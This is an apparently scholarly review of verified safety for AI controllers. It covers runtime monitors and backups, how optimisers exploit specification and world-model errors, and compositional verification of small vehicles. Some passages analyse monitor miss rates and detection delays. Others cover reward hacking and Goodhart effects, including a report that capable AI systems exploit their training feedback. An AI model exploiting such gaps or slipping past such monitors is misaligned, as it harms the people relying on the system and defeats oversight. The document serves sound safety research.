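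Mehmood and colleagues let the last instruction of a plan repeat forever, which suits a parked car or an aircraft flying in circles. A grid can't be run this way, because a fixed output fails as soon as demand changes. A plan for the grid would have to end by handing control to a rule that follows demand and is known to be stable, an option Mehmood and colleagues also mention. Someone would therefore still have to verify a backup over a long horizon, although a simple rule is easier to verify than a neural network.

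A model error can do less damage here than in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, where a single error ended the guarantee. After an unexpected event, the decision module measures the new state and can approve a new plan from there. The error leads to harm only if no safe plan is left, the controllers fail to find one, or the module approves a bad plan because the model is still wrong.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations of up to 15 F-16 aircraft flying towards the same point. The backup consisted of neural networks for avoiding collisions between two aircraft, and with 15 they failed to keep a safe distance. With the decision module, no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet, against a required 1,500. This small margin shows how rarely the module has to interfere, but also how much it depends on the model it uses to predict the flights, which was the same model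 that simulated them. For real aircraft, engineers would have to add the model's error to the required distance.

### How quickly a monitor notices a mismatch

Simplex relies on the world model, so something else has to test whether that model is right. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats this test as a betting game. The monitor starts with £1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that would not make money on average under any distribution the model allows. It raises an alarm if its money ever reaches £20. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/20, as with the gambler in the fair casino.

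In one of their examples, a robot tries to step to the right, and the model puts its chance of success between 0.65 and 0.85. One permitted bet multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at 0.85 the average multiplier is only 0.995. If a wind that the model omits raises the true chance to 0.95, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.045 per step. It then takes about 67 steps to reach £20. In general, detection takes about

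ln(1/α) / g

steps, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and g is the average growth of the logarithm per step.

Rare events make g very small. For example, if the demand model gives a 0.1% chance of demand exceeding the reserve and the true chance is 0.3%, even the best possible bet has a g of about 0.0013. Detection then takes about 2,300 steps, or eight days, and by then demand will have exceeded the reserve about seven times. If the model rules an event out entirely, the first occurrence triggers the alarm, but that is too late if the event is a blackout.

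Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 test cases, with up to 10,000 steps per run. When the model was right, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case. Of the mismatched runs detected by an ideal monitor given the true probabilities, their new design missed 5.0%, and two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. On the grid, 10,000 steps would take 35 days, so a monitor might detect many of the mismatches only after they had caused damage.

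A monitor can also test only the part of the model that the proof uses. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, watch a safety certificate, a function of the state whose average change at each step must stay below a set limit for the proof to hold. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 5% and simulated several faults, with 50 runs for each:

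| Fault | Runs detected by the best monitor | Median delay of that monitor, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Controller with 20% less effect | 50 | 1,349 |
| Controller with 5% less effect | 19 | Not reported |

Collecting 732 observations at five-minute intervals takes two and a half days. With the weakest controller fault, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but the effect was too small to distinguish from random variation.

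The systems were not necessarily unsafe during these delays. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of imminent harm. They also show how to make a monitor more sensitive early in a run, though this raises the bound on false alarms. When they linked such monitors to a preset intervention on a robot policy, fewer runs became unsafe.

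### False alarms and misleading tests

The betting guarantee covers a single run of the monitor. If operators restart it every morning with α = 0.05, it may raise about 18 false alarms a year on average, whereas the chance of even one is at most 5% if they let it run all year. But a monitor that has lost most of its money during months of normal operation may be slow to detect a new fault, so Giacobbe and colleagues keep some money in reserve for new bets.

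Many robot monitors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, so a new successful run triggers a false alarm with probability at most 1/20. As *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) specifies, this guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the monitor misses failures.

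Real conditions often differ. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that a change of background colour might set off its monitor. In the real-robot tests of *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one detector raised a false alarm in about 60% of successful runs.

High test scores can also be misleading. If failed runs last longer than successful ones, a monitor can score well just by measuring elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a test in which a simple counter separated failures from successes perfectly. In the same work, controlling for early exposure cut another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

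### When the backup cannot recover

An alarm is useful only while the system is still recoverable. Suppose an unmodelled fault puts the load on a line 0.2 gigawatts off course, the deviation grows by 10% per step, and the backup can correct at most 0.5 gigawatts. The deviation is 0.47 gigawatts after nine steps and 0.52 after ten. The monitor therefore has to detect the fault and the backup has to take over within nine steps, or 45 minutes, which is far less than the delays in the table. If the fault immediately causes a deviation of 0.6 gigawatts, the backup cannot correct it even if the alarm is instant.

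Engineers also have to estimate which states are recoverable. Including too many can make the decision module switch too late, while including too few makes it switch too early and wastes much of the advanced controller's ability. To address this, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute recoverable regions in advance for several backups and combine them during operation. Their wheeled robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the average check took 0.028 milliseconds. Looking one step ahead was enough when the robot behaved as modelled. Under more realistic dynamics, the necessary look-ahead depended on effects the model omitted, so engineers can't derive it from the model alone.

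Some safety filters correct the advanced controller's actions instead of switching to a backup. They search for the smallest change that makes an action safe. Jäger and colleagues point out that limits on the controls or conflicting constraints can leave such a filter with no permissible action.

### The grid budget with a monitor

We can include a monitor in the error budget only if we assume that a mismatch is one it could notice, such as a type of equipment fault that the model omits. But the model term also covers errors that no monitor would catch. If the model gives demand a 50% chance of rising and the true chance is 50.01%, ε is 0.0001, but even the best bet against the model would take about 1,400 years to reveal the error.

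Suppose, then, that a noticeable mismatch occurs with probability 0.028 per day. The monitor misses a fraction m of mismatches, or catches them too late, and the backup fails in a fraction f of the remaining cases. The daily model term becomes

0.028 × [m + (1 − m)f].

With m and f both at 0.1%, this is about 0.00006, roughly 500 times lower than without the monitor. The total for the day is about 0.00106. If this bound holds every morning, regardless of what happened on earlier days, the chance of harm within a year is at most 1 − (1 − 0.00106)^365, or about 0.32.

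Almost all of that comes from the specification gap of 0.001 per day. Even a perfect monitor and backup would leave the yearly figure at 0.31, because a monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, not with what people want. When the system cuts off the hospital, every reading may be as predicted. The model term is much smaller than before, but over a year it still comes to about 0.02, 20 times the regulator's whole limit.

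The calculation also requires both 0.1% figures to hold *when a mismatch occurs*. If engineers measured them on ordinary days, using them here assumes that mismatches don't make the monitor or the backup more likely to fail. But a storm that causes an unmodelled fault may also cut off the sensors. And if engineers verified the backup in the same world model, the mismatch that triggers the alarm may also invalidate the backup's proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup in their self-driving car example its own world model with weaker assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that adding redundant components offers limited protection, because learned components often share design faults.

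| Assumption about the monitor and backup | Model term per day | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails in 0.1% of mismatches | 0.00006 | 0.32 |
| As above, but 1% of mismatches also disable the monitor | 0.00034 | 0.39 |
| The monitor misses 5% of mismatches | 0.0014 | 0.59 |
| Each fails on 0.1% of days, possibly the days with mismatches | 0.002 | 0.67 |

The 5% in the third row is the best miss rate that Kurečka and colleagues measured against their ideal monitor. The last row uses the union bound, which doesn't assume independence. It is about 35 times worse than the first row for the model term, although both start from 0.1%.

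False alarms also add risk, because each one switches the grid to the backup. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per day and a backup that fails 0.1% of the time, false alarms add 0.00005 to the daily risk, which nearly doubles the model term in the first row.

### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that sound over-approximations can be useful, thinks planning for monitoring is an excellent idea. But he argues that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, because a real guarantee would leave nothing to watch for.

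A verifier proves that if the world behaves as the model allows, the probability of breaking the rules is at most v. Monitoring is a sensible addition to this conditional guarantee because it tests whether the world does behave that way. An unconditional guarantee would limit the probability of harm on the real grid, whatever the grid does, and if that limit were very low, monitoring would add little. ARIA's original programme plan proposed monitoring the quantities on which the safety proof relies.

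ARIA's current plan goes further and includes systems whose main controller, monitor and backup would be certified as a single unit. The combined certificate can rest on the weaker condition that either the model is right, or the alarm comes in time and the backup's own assumptions hold. The certificate is still conditional, so Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the word "guarantee", which suggests more certainty than such a certificate can offer.

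The objection also applies to the numbers. A proof can't supply the monitor's miss rate for faults that nobody has thought of, so engineers have to estimate it from experience. By the rule of three, they would need to see the monitor catch about 3,000 mismatches in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.1% of them. The grid in this example has about ten mismatches a year, so this would take about 300 years. Engineers can inject artificial faults much faster, but then they have to assume that the monitor will do as well on real ones.

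## Errors that an optimising system seeks out

Test results can also lose their value because of how developers pick a policy. Training, planning, and trial and error all produce many candidates and keep the one that scores best under the world model and the specification. A candidate may score well because it is good or because the model or specification is wrong about it. Selecting by score favours both kinds, so errors that are rare among all candidates may be common among those selected.

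### Choosing the best of n

Suppose a program generates daily plans for the grid at random, and reviewers find that one plan in 10,000 satisfies every written rule but would do serious harm, for instance by cutting off the hospital. For a random plan, the specification gap η is then 0.0001. Now let the program generate n plans and use the cheapest one that satisfies the rules. It can choose a plan of the harmful kind only if at least one of the n plans is of that kind, so by the union bound

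P(the chosen plan is harmful) ≤ nη.

With n = 100 candidate plans, a gap of η = 0.0001 may become 0.01. With n = 10,000, the bound is 1, which is vacuous. The bound holds for any kind of bad event and any way of choosing among the plans. If the plans are independent, the exact maximum is 1 − (1 − η)^n, or about 0.63 for n = 10,000.

The risk reaches this maximum if every harmful plan scores better than every harmless one. That could nearly be true here, because a plan that cuts off a district saves the cost of supplying it. If harm were unrelated to cost, the probability would stay at 0.0001, and if harmful plans cost more than harmless ones, the search would lower it. The average is 0.0001 in all three cases.

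The benefits of a longer search grow much more slowly than this bound on the risk. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, in a model where quality is normally distributed, the best of N candidates is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical one. This limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates therefore raises the limit on the gain by about 40% and the limit on the risk by a factor of 100. More capable AI systems may also search harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that they are more likely to exploit the feedback processes used to train them.

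### From best-of-n to density ratios

The same reasoning applies to any change between testing and use. Suppose no behaviour is more than κ times as likely in deployment as it was in the tests. Then no event is more than κ times as likely either:

P_deployment(E) ≤ κ · P_test(E).

Researchers call κ a density ratio or coverage coefficient. Choosing the best of n gives a κ of at most n.

For a policy that makes many decisions, the ratios multiply. Suppose a retrained grid controller never makes any action more than 1% more likely than the tested version did. After one day of 288 decisions, κ could be as high as 1.01^288, or about 18. After a year it could be about 10^454. If the new controller does something the old one never did, κ is infinite and the tests give no bound. More human judgements of the old data can't fix this. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under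 Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that if the data don't cover some feature the best policy uses, no strategy for choosing examples to label can recover its reward.

Developers can choose their tests to account for the optimiser's search. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a family of policies that optimisation might produce. For each behaviour, it takes the highest probability that any of these policies assigns, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting "envelope" has the smallest worst-case κ of any test distribution, equal to the sum before rescaling. This κ is 1 if all the policies behave alike, but 50 if there are 50 policies with no behaviours in common, in which case developers need as many tests as if they had tested each policy separately. The envelope therefore helps most when the policies that the search might produce are similar, which is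 hard to guarantee for a powerful optimiser.

### What regularisation limits

Developers often use regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy they have already tested. Its effect on rare events depends on how they measure the change. For each of three measures, the table gives the highest probability that an event could reach if its probability was 0.0001 under the reference policy and the measured change was the same as for choosing the best of 100 candidates.

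| Measure of change | Value for the best of 100 | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 0.01 |
| Average density ratio under the new policy | 50 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 | 0.47 |

KL divergence is often used in training language models, but it is by far the weakest of the three for this purpose. The logarithm in its definition lets a policy make one rare behaviour thousands of times more likely without exceeding the limit.

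The average density ratio, C, also determines how far a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that generates several answers to a question and a reward model that scores them. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is e, a standard inequality limits its average error on another policy's answers to

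e√C.

Low training error can go together with a large loss. Suppose 10,000 plans are equally common in the records. A learned judge correctly gives 9,999 of them a score of 0.9, but it gives the last one a score of 1 when the correct score is 0. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but a search for the highest score picks the bad plan every time and loses 0.9. For a policy that always picks this plan, C is 10,000 and e√C is 1, the whole scale.

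A limit on C prevents this. With C at most 100, the policy can give the bad plan a probability of at most 0.1. But the limit also blocks excellent plans that happen to be rare in the records. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. For C of 16 or more, every method, however much computation it uses, falls short in some cases by at least ¼e√C compared with a policy whose average density ratio is at most C. With e = 0.01 and C = 400, that is a loss of 0.05. The data don't show whether an unusual plan with a high score is a rare success or a rare mistake by the judge.

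Within these limits, better methods help. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection eventually gets worse as N grows, and present an alternative that doesn't. It discounts high scores for unlikely answers, then samples answers using the adjusted scores. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-N answers became more accurate and then less accurate, while their scores kept rising. With the new method, accuracy didn't fall and scores eventually stopped rising.

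These results concern average quality, but a safety guarantee needs much more. The grid's daily specification gap had to be about one in a million to meet the regulator's limit. If the only restriction on a new policy is that C is at most 100, the corresponding probability under the reference policy has to be about 10⁻¹⁴. If the largest ratio is at most 100, 10⁻⁸ is enough.

Someone also has to know the ratio. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against the worst true reward that is still correlated with the written one. The method estimates density ratios with a neural network, with the option of clipping large ratios during training. Clipping keeps the calculation stable, but if the real ratio for some behaviour is 10,000 and the software clips it at 100, the estimated risk from that behaviour could be a hundred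 times too low.

### Goodhart's law and incomplete rules

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of it for objectives that omit some of what people value. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. The written objective includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser pursues it as far as it can.

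Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at some state of the world, every attribute that the objective doesn't mention is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective does mention.

They illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The written objective covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 for each of the others, a total of 18.8. Optimisation may at first raise the total by evening out the four values, up to 20 when each is 5. If the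 system continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, a total of 14.1.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss eventually exceeds any chosen amount. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, and that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the first condition excludes every measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. The objection matters for safety guarantees because a probability of harm cannot exceed 1.

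Neth suggests a condition that also covers these cases. It holds when some attribute missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. By the first theorem, complete optimisation then leaves people worse off. In one of Neth's examples, value is the sum of two attributes, x and y, with 2^x + 2^y at most 20, and the objective mentions only x. Optimisation ends with a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if x and y both started at 3 but a gain if both started at 2. An incomplete objective is therefore most dangerous where things already work well, as they do on most power grids.

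Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the optimiser to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions. Neth replies that the second remedy requires measuring all the attributes, even though the objective was incomplete because they were hard to measure. The first has a similar problem, because a verifier can't prove that a policy leaves the hospital's supply unchanged if neither the rules nor the model contain a hospital.

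### How far a policy can safely follow a proxy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the effect occurs. They generated small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies, and optimised each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't predict how often carefully written specifications fail, but it shows that the effect doesn't require an unusual setting.

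They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in this space. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both increase at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

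This gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the next step is at an angle φ from the proxy. The step and the true reward are then at most θ + φ apart, so the true reward can't fall as long as θ + φ is at most 90 degrees. This is equivalent to

cos φ ≥ sin θ.

Here cos φ is the proxy's rate of increase as a share of its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, developers should stop when this share falls below 50%. If θ is 10 degrees, they can continue until it falls below 17%.

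With the correct θ, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. For a safety guarantee, the estimate would also have to account for considerations that the experts forgot.

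Neth discusses a simpler version, which is to stop when things are clearly getting worse and then look for a better objective. People only need to notice the direction of change. That may be enough for a school that teaches to the test, where the damage builds up over years, but on a power grid the first clear sign of trouble could be a blackout.

### Policies that exploit the world model

A planner can exploit errors in a world model in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to establish safety. Suppose 10,000 plans all have the same true risk, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. Checking plans at random will reveal no bias, but the plan with the lowest estimated risk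 will look safer than it is by, on average, nearly four standard deviations of the error.

Optimisation cannot push the error above the ε in the combined inequality, because ε is already the largest error that any search could find. It can push the error above an average, which may be all that developers have. Suppose the demand and load-flow models are exact except when several lines are close to their ratings, where they are completely wrong. Past operators avoided these states, which make up one in 10,000 of the recorded periods, so the average error is 0.0001. If a new policy visits them as often as the operators did, the probability that the model and the grid diverge within a day of 288 periods is at most 288 × 0.0001, or about 0.029. But power is often cheaper when lines are heavily loaded, so a policy that minimises cost may visit these states more often. If it visits them 35 times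 as often, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves a general bound of this form, in which κ multiplies the average error on the training data. It calls κ the critical bottleneck, since the guarantee is void if the data don't cover the states an exploiting policy would visit.

One defence is to charge the policy for entering states that the model knows little about. Let u(s, a) be an upper limit on the model's error for state s and action a. By the same coupling argument as for the combined inequality, the probability of breaking the rules on the real grid is at most

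v + the average of Σ u(s, a) over simulated runs,

where the sum covers the steps of a run. The verifier can calculate both parts without access to the real grid. MOPO, which Wang and colleagues list among the defences, subtracts a similar penalty from the reward, so that the policy learns to stay in familiar states.

If u is correct everywhere, the bound holds for every policy, including one picked by a search from millions. In practice, developers often estimate u by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Models that all learned from the same mild winters may agree and still be wrong. The penalty is then small in states where their shared error is large, and a search for low predicted risk may lead to those states.

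Another defence is to train the model against the policies that would exploit it. *Theoretical Foundations* sets this up as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. Searching for that policy directly is difficult, so the second player instead maximises a reward equal to the model's error at each step. The paper proves that the largest gap in value is at most a constant times the largest total error that any policy can collect. The method gathers new data where this player finds large errors, retrains the model, and repeats.

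In five simulated control tasks, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive states, such as those with ground contact or joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. In the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in sensitive states fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the worse model. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained entirely inside the improved models did almost as well as possible in the original environments, while policies trained inside conventionally learned models failed in three of the four.

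This is good evidence that the method makes models harder to exploit, but it doesn't yet give a guarantee. The theorem requires the largest total error that *any* policy can collect, and a search may not find it. The error-seeking policy also has to act in the real environment, so the operators of a power grid would have to steer the grid towards the states in which they trust their model least.

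### Three replies from proponents

Proponents of guarantee-based safety have several answers to Goodhart's law. Each can restore a uniform bound (one that holds for every policy the search could return), but the conditions differ.

One answer is to use specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A reward may have no upper limit, but in the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues a specification's score never exceeds 1. Once a policy reaches the required score, there is no reason to push further. To see how much this helps, suppose the program generates random plans and uses the first one that passes the rules. If a share a of all plans pass, the chosen plan is harmful with probability

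η / a.

With η = 0.0001 and half of all plans passing, this probability is 0.0002. It doesn't grow with the number of plans the program could have tried, which is a large improvement over best-of-n. But if only one plan in 1,000 passes, the probability is 0.1, because a demanding specification is a strong filter. The benefit also disappears if operators collect n passing plans and choose the cheapest. The limit is then nη/a, even though the specification is bounded. So this reply works if the rules are easy to satisfy and nothing else in the system rewards a longer search, but few businesses would run a grid under those conditions.

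Another answer is to write rules that are stricter than necessary but sufficient for safety. If every history that follows the rules is acceptable, η is zero for every policy, and the search has no gap to find. A rule against disconnecting any customer would have protected the hospital without mentioning it. The drawback is that the verifier rejects many good policies, and in a severe shortage it may reject all of them. The rule must also be sufficient in every case, because one that works in 99.99% of cases again gives only an average, and the search may find the remaining 0.01%. Sound over-approximation does the same for the world model, as long as the set it defines contains the truth in the states that the optimiser prefers as well as in the familiar ones.

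The remaining answer is to verify each policy that the system proposes, instead of relying on averages over other policies. A sound proof about one policy stays true however many candidates came before it. If the evidence comes from random tests, some candidates may pass by luck, but developers can correct for this by running more tests on each one. Showing with 95% confidence that one policy's failure rate is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Making the same claim about all 10,000 candidates at once takes about 12,200 tests for each, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Developers can also choose a policy first and then run 3,000 fresh tests on it, provided they don't keep trying new candidates until one passes.

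Verifying each policy restores the bound on v, but only relative to the model and the rules. It has no effect on η, and it covers the model's errors only if ε, u or the set of possible models is valid for every policy. It also makes bugs in the verifier more dangerous, because a search for policies that pass the verifier can also find policies that it passes by mistake. This is another reason to have a small, separate program check every proof.

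## Experiments on systems verified in parts

A whole aircraft or power grid is usually too complex for one proof. Engineers can instead divide it into components, verify each one separately and combine the results. Researchers have tried this on small driving, flying and taxiing systems that contain neural networks or noisy sensors. In one experiment the combined bound was about twice as tight as the bound from testing the whole system, and in another it was about 80 times looser.

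### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component must do when its inputs and surroundings meet certain conditions. On the grid, the forecaster's contract might require the demand forecast to be within 200 megawatts of the truth if the weather data are less than an hour old. The dispatch controller's contract might require that no line exceed its rating if the forecast is within 200 megawatts. If both contracts hold and the weather data are less than an hour old, no line exceeds its rating. The controller can be verified against its contract without analyzing how the forecaster works.

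*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) presents the general rule for two components M₁ and M₂, a safety property P and an assumption A. If M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then the two together satisfy P. In the paper's example, a car has to stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. One contract is that the car stops in time if the perception network reports red, and the other is that the network reports red when the light is red.

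Ordinary engineering methods can establish the contract about stopping. The contract about the network is much harder to establish, because a tiny change to an image can make a network report green. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose to prove it only in small regions around examples with known labels. They applied this method to a network that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft, and proved 177 regions safe. The network never gives a wrong answer in 125 of them, and never gives one particular wrong answer in the other 52. The contract guarantees nothing outside these regions, so the system needs a guard that recognises unfamiliar inputs and switches to a safe action.

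Components can also depend on each other in a circle, like the forecaster and the pricing program in an earlier example, whose errors fed into each other. The proof then has to use induction over time, where each component's guarantee up to one step justifies the other's assumption at the next step.

A contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumption is false, so the probability that it holds can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster's contract applies only on freezing days, which make up 5% of the year. The contract then holds on at least 95% of days, even if every forecast on a freezing day is wrong. The probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the assumption is true.

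### Adding failures and multiplying confidences

Contracts about neural networks usually hold only with some probability, and engineers know that probability only with some confidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and plain assumptions into one argument. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and another with probability at least p₂ at confidence c₂, the tool concludes that both hold with probability at least

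p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂.

The probability part is the union bound, but the confidence part assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. This might fail if, for example, both came from the same faulty simulator. Dropping the assumption lowers the combined confidence only slightly when there are few contracts. Two confidences of 99.9% multiply to 99.8001%, and the union bound gives 99.8%. With a thousand contracts at 99.9% each, however, multiplication gives 37% and the union bound gives 0%.

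Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule for combining contracts that cover different conditions. Suppose a proof shows that a component works in good weather. Tests then only have to cover bad weather, which saves simulation time. The overall probability of success is the average of the two results, weighted by how common each kind of weather is.

### A braking car and a drone

In the first case study, a simulated car must stay more than five metres behind the car ahead. This car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is wide enough. The laser's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee the same if there is no rain or snow. The median is within 0.1 metres of the true distance, whatever the camera reports, when both conditions hold. They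 hold in 35% of the scenes, so the tool simulated only the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the perception system had a proven success rate of at least 95.59%. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking works with a probability of at least 99%. The bound for the whole car is therefore 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at a confidence of 99.8%. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of simulation gave lower bounds of 92.55% for perception and 91.55% for the car.

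The paper describes the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a single block, but the argument that the tool printed for this figure also includes a perception contract and an assumed braking contract. The comparison therefore measures the value of the sensor guarantees and doesn't show how much dividing the car into parts helped or hurt. The division may well have hurt, because a single reading that is off by 0.2 metres breaks the perception contract even if the car would still have stopped in time.

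The published counts also give a reason to doubt the higher figure. In the run without sensor guarantees, the perception system met its contract in 93.88% of 3,594 simulations. This is below 95.59%, the minimum that the other argument gives for the same contract in the same scenario, and the gap is too large to be chance. This may be because the simulated radar or laser is sometimes less accurate than assumed, even in good conditions. Even if the rules for combining contracts are sound, a false assumption about one sensor carries through to the bound for the whole car.

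The second case study compares testing a whole system with combining evidence about its parts. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind, using satellite navigation and a camera to estimate its position. It has to stay at least a metre from the wall and the floor, and to approach them when it is too far away. The complete drone made 1,752 test flights without a failure, which implies a success probability of at least 99.61%, at a confidence of 99.9%. For the combined argument, Vin and colleagues assumed that the sensors and motors perform as specified in good conditions. A proof covered 53% of the scenes, and 1,738 simulated flights without a failure covered the rest. Together, these gave a lower bound of 99.81% on the success probability.

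This halves the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. In general, if a proof covers a share s of the scenes and the tests find no failures, the limit is multiplied by about 1 − s. A proof for 99.9% of scenes would lower it a thousandfold. But the easiest scenes to prove are probably those where failures were already rare, so the true failure rate may not change.

In the car study, the researchers wrote the proofs by hand, which took significant time. In the drone study, where the system was about as complex, an AI coding tool wrote the proofs in a few minutes and the proof checker Lean confirmed them.

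### A verified model far more pessimistic than the system

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measured how much a verified bound can understate a system's real performance. In their simplest experiment, a simulated agent has to come within two units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint only through a noisy sensor. Their method has three steps:

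1. They divide the area into 576 square tiles, collect 200 sensor readings in each, and compute an interval for the probability of each possible reading. The result is an interval Markov model.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that these intervals allow.
3. They collect new data from the place where the agent will operate and estimate how likely it is that the true probabilities there lie inside the intervals.

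The verified probability of success was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the agent started. In the experiment that also measured actual performance, the verified minimum was 0.58, but the agent succeeded in every run, so its true success rate was at least 0.9947 at 99% confidence. The verified minimum allows a failure rate of up to 42%, about 80 times the highest rate compatible with the tests.

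This looseness comes from the over-approximation. The model covered every transition the real agent made, but contained about five times as many. The checker can also use the worst probabilities in every tile. In a separate test, shrinking the tiles from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the verified success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998. The starting position for that test isn't given, and 0.9998 doesn't match the range of 0.69 to 0.84 for tiles of the same size, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

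The intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the published algorithm divides the permitted error α only among the possible readings in one tile. A claim about all 576 tiles at once would require dividing α among the tiles as well.

The third step attempts to measure whether the model still applies after conditions change, which most verification work assumes. Without added sensor error, the estimated probability that the model was still valid was between 0.65 and 0.78. It fell to zero when the researchers added a constant error large enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or less. The estimate separated these two cases perfectly. However, the experiment left out smaller errors, where an operator would most need an answer, because the researchers weren't certain whether the model still covered them.

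The reported probabilities are also medians over the tiles, while the theorem covers only the most conservative version of the method. A median of 0.78 means that half the tiles have a probability of 0.78 or less. If every tile had exactly 0.78 and the tiles were independent, the probability that all 576 were valid would be about 10⁻⁶². The median therefore can't serve as the confidence parameter of a guarantee, though it is a good warning sign.

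### An aircraft on the taxiway

Boeing has developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. Nobody can write an exact model of everything the camera might see, so *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities. These come from counting how often the network gave each answer for each true position in 11,108 images. A model checker can then model the whole system as a small Markov chain, however large the network is.

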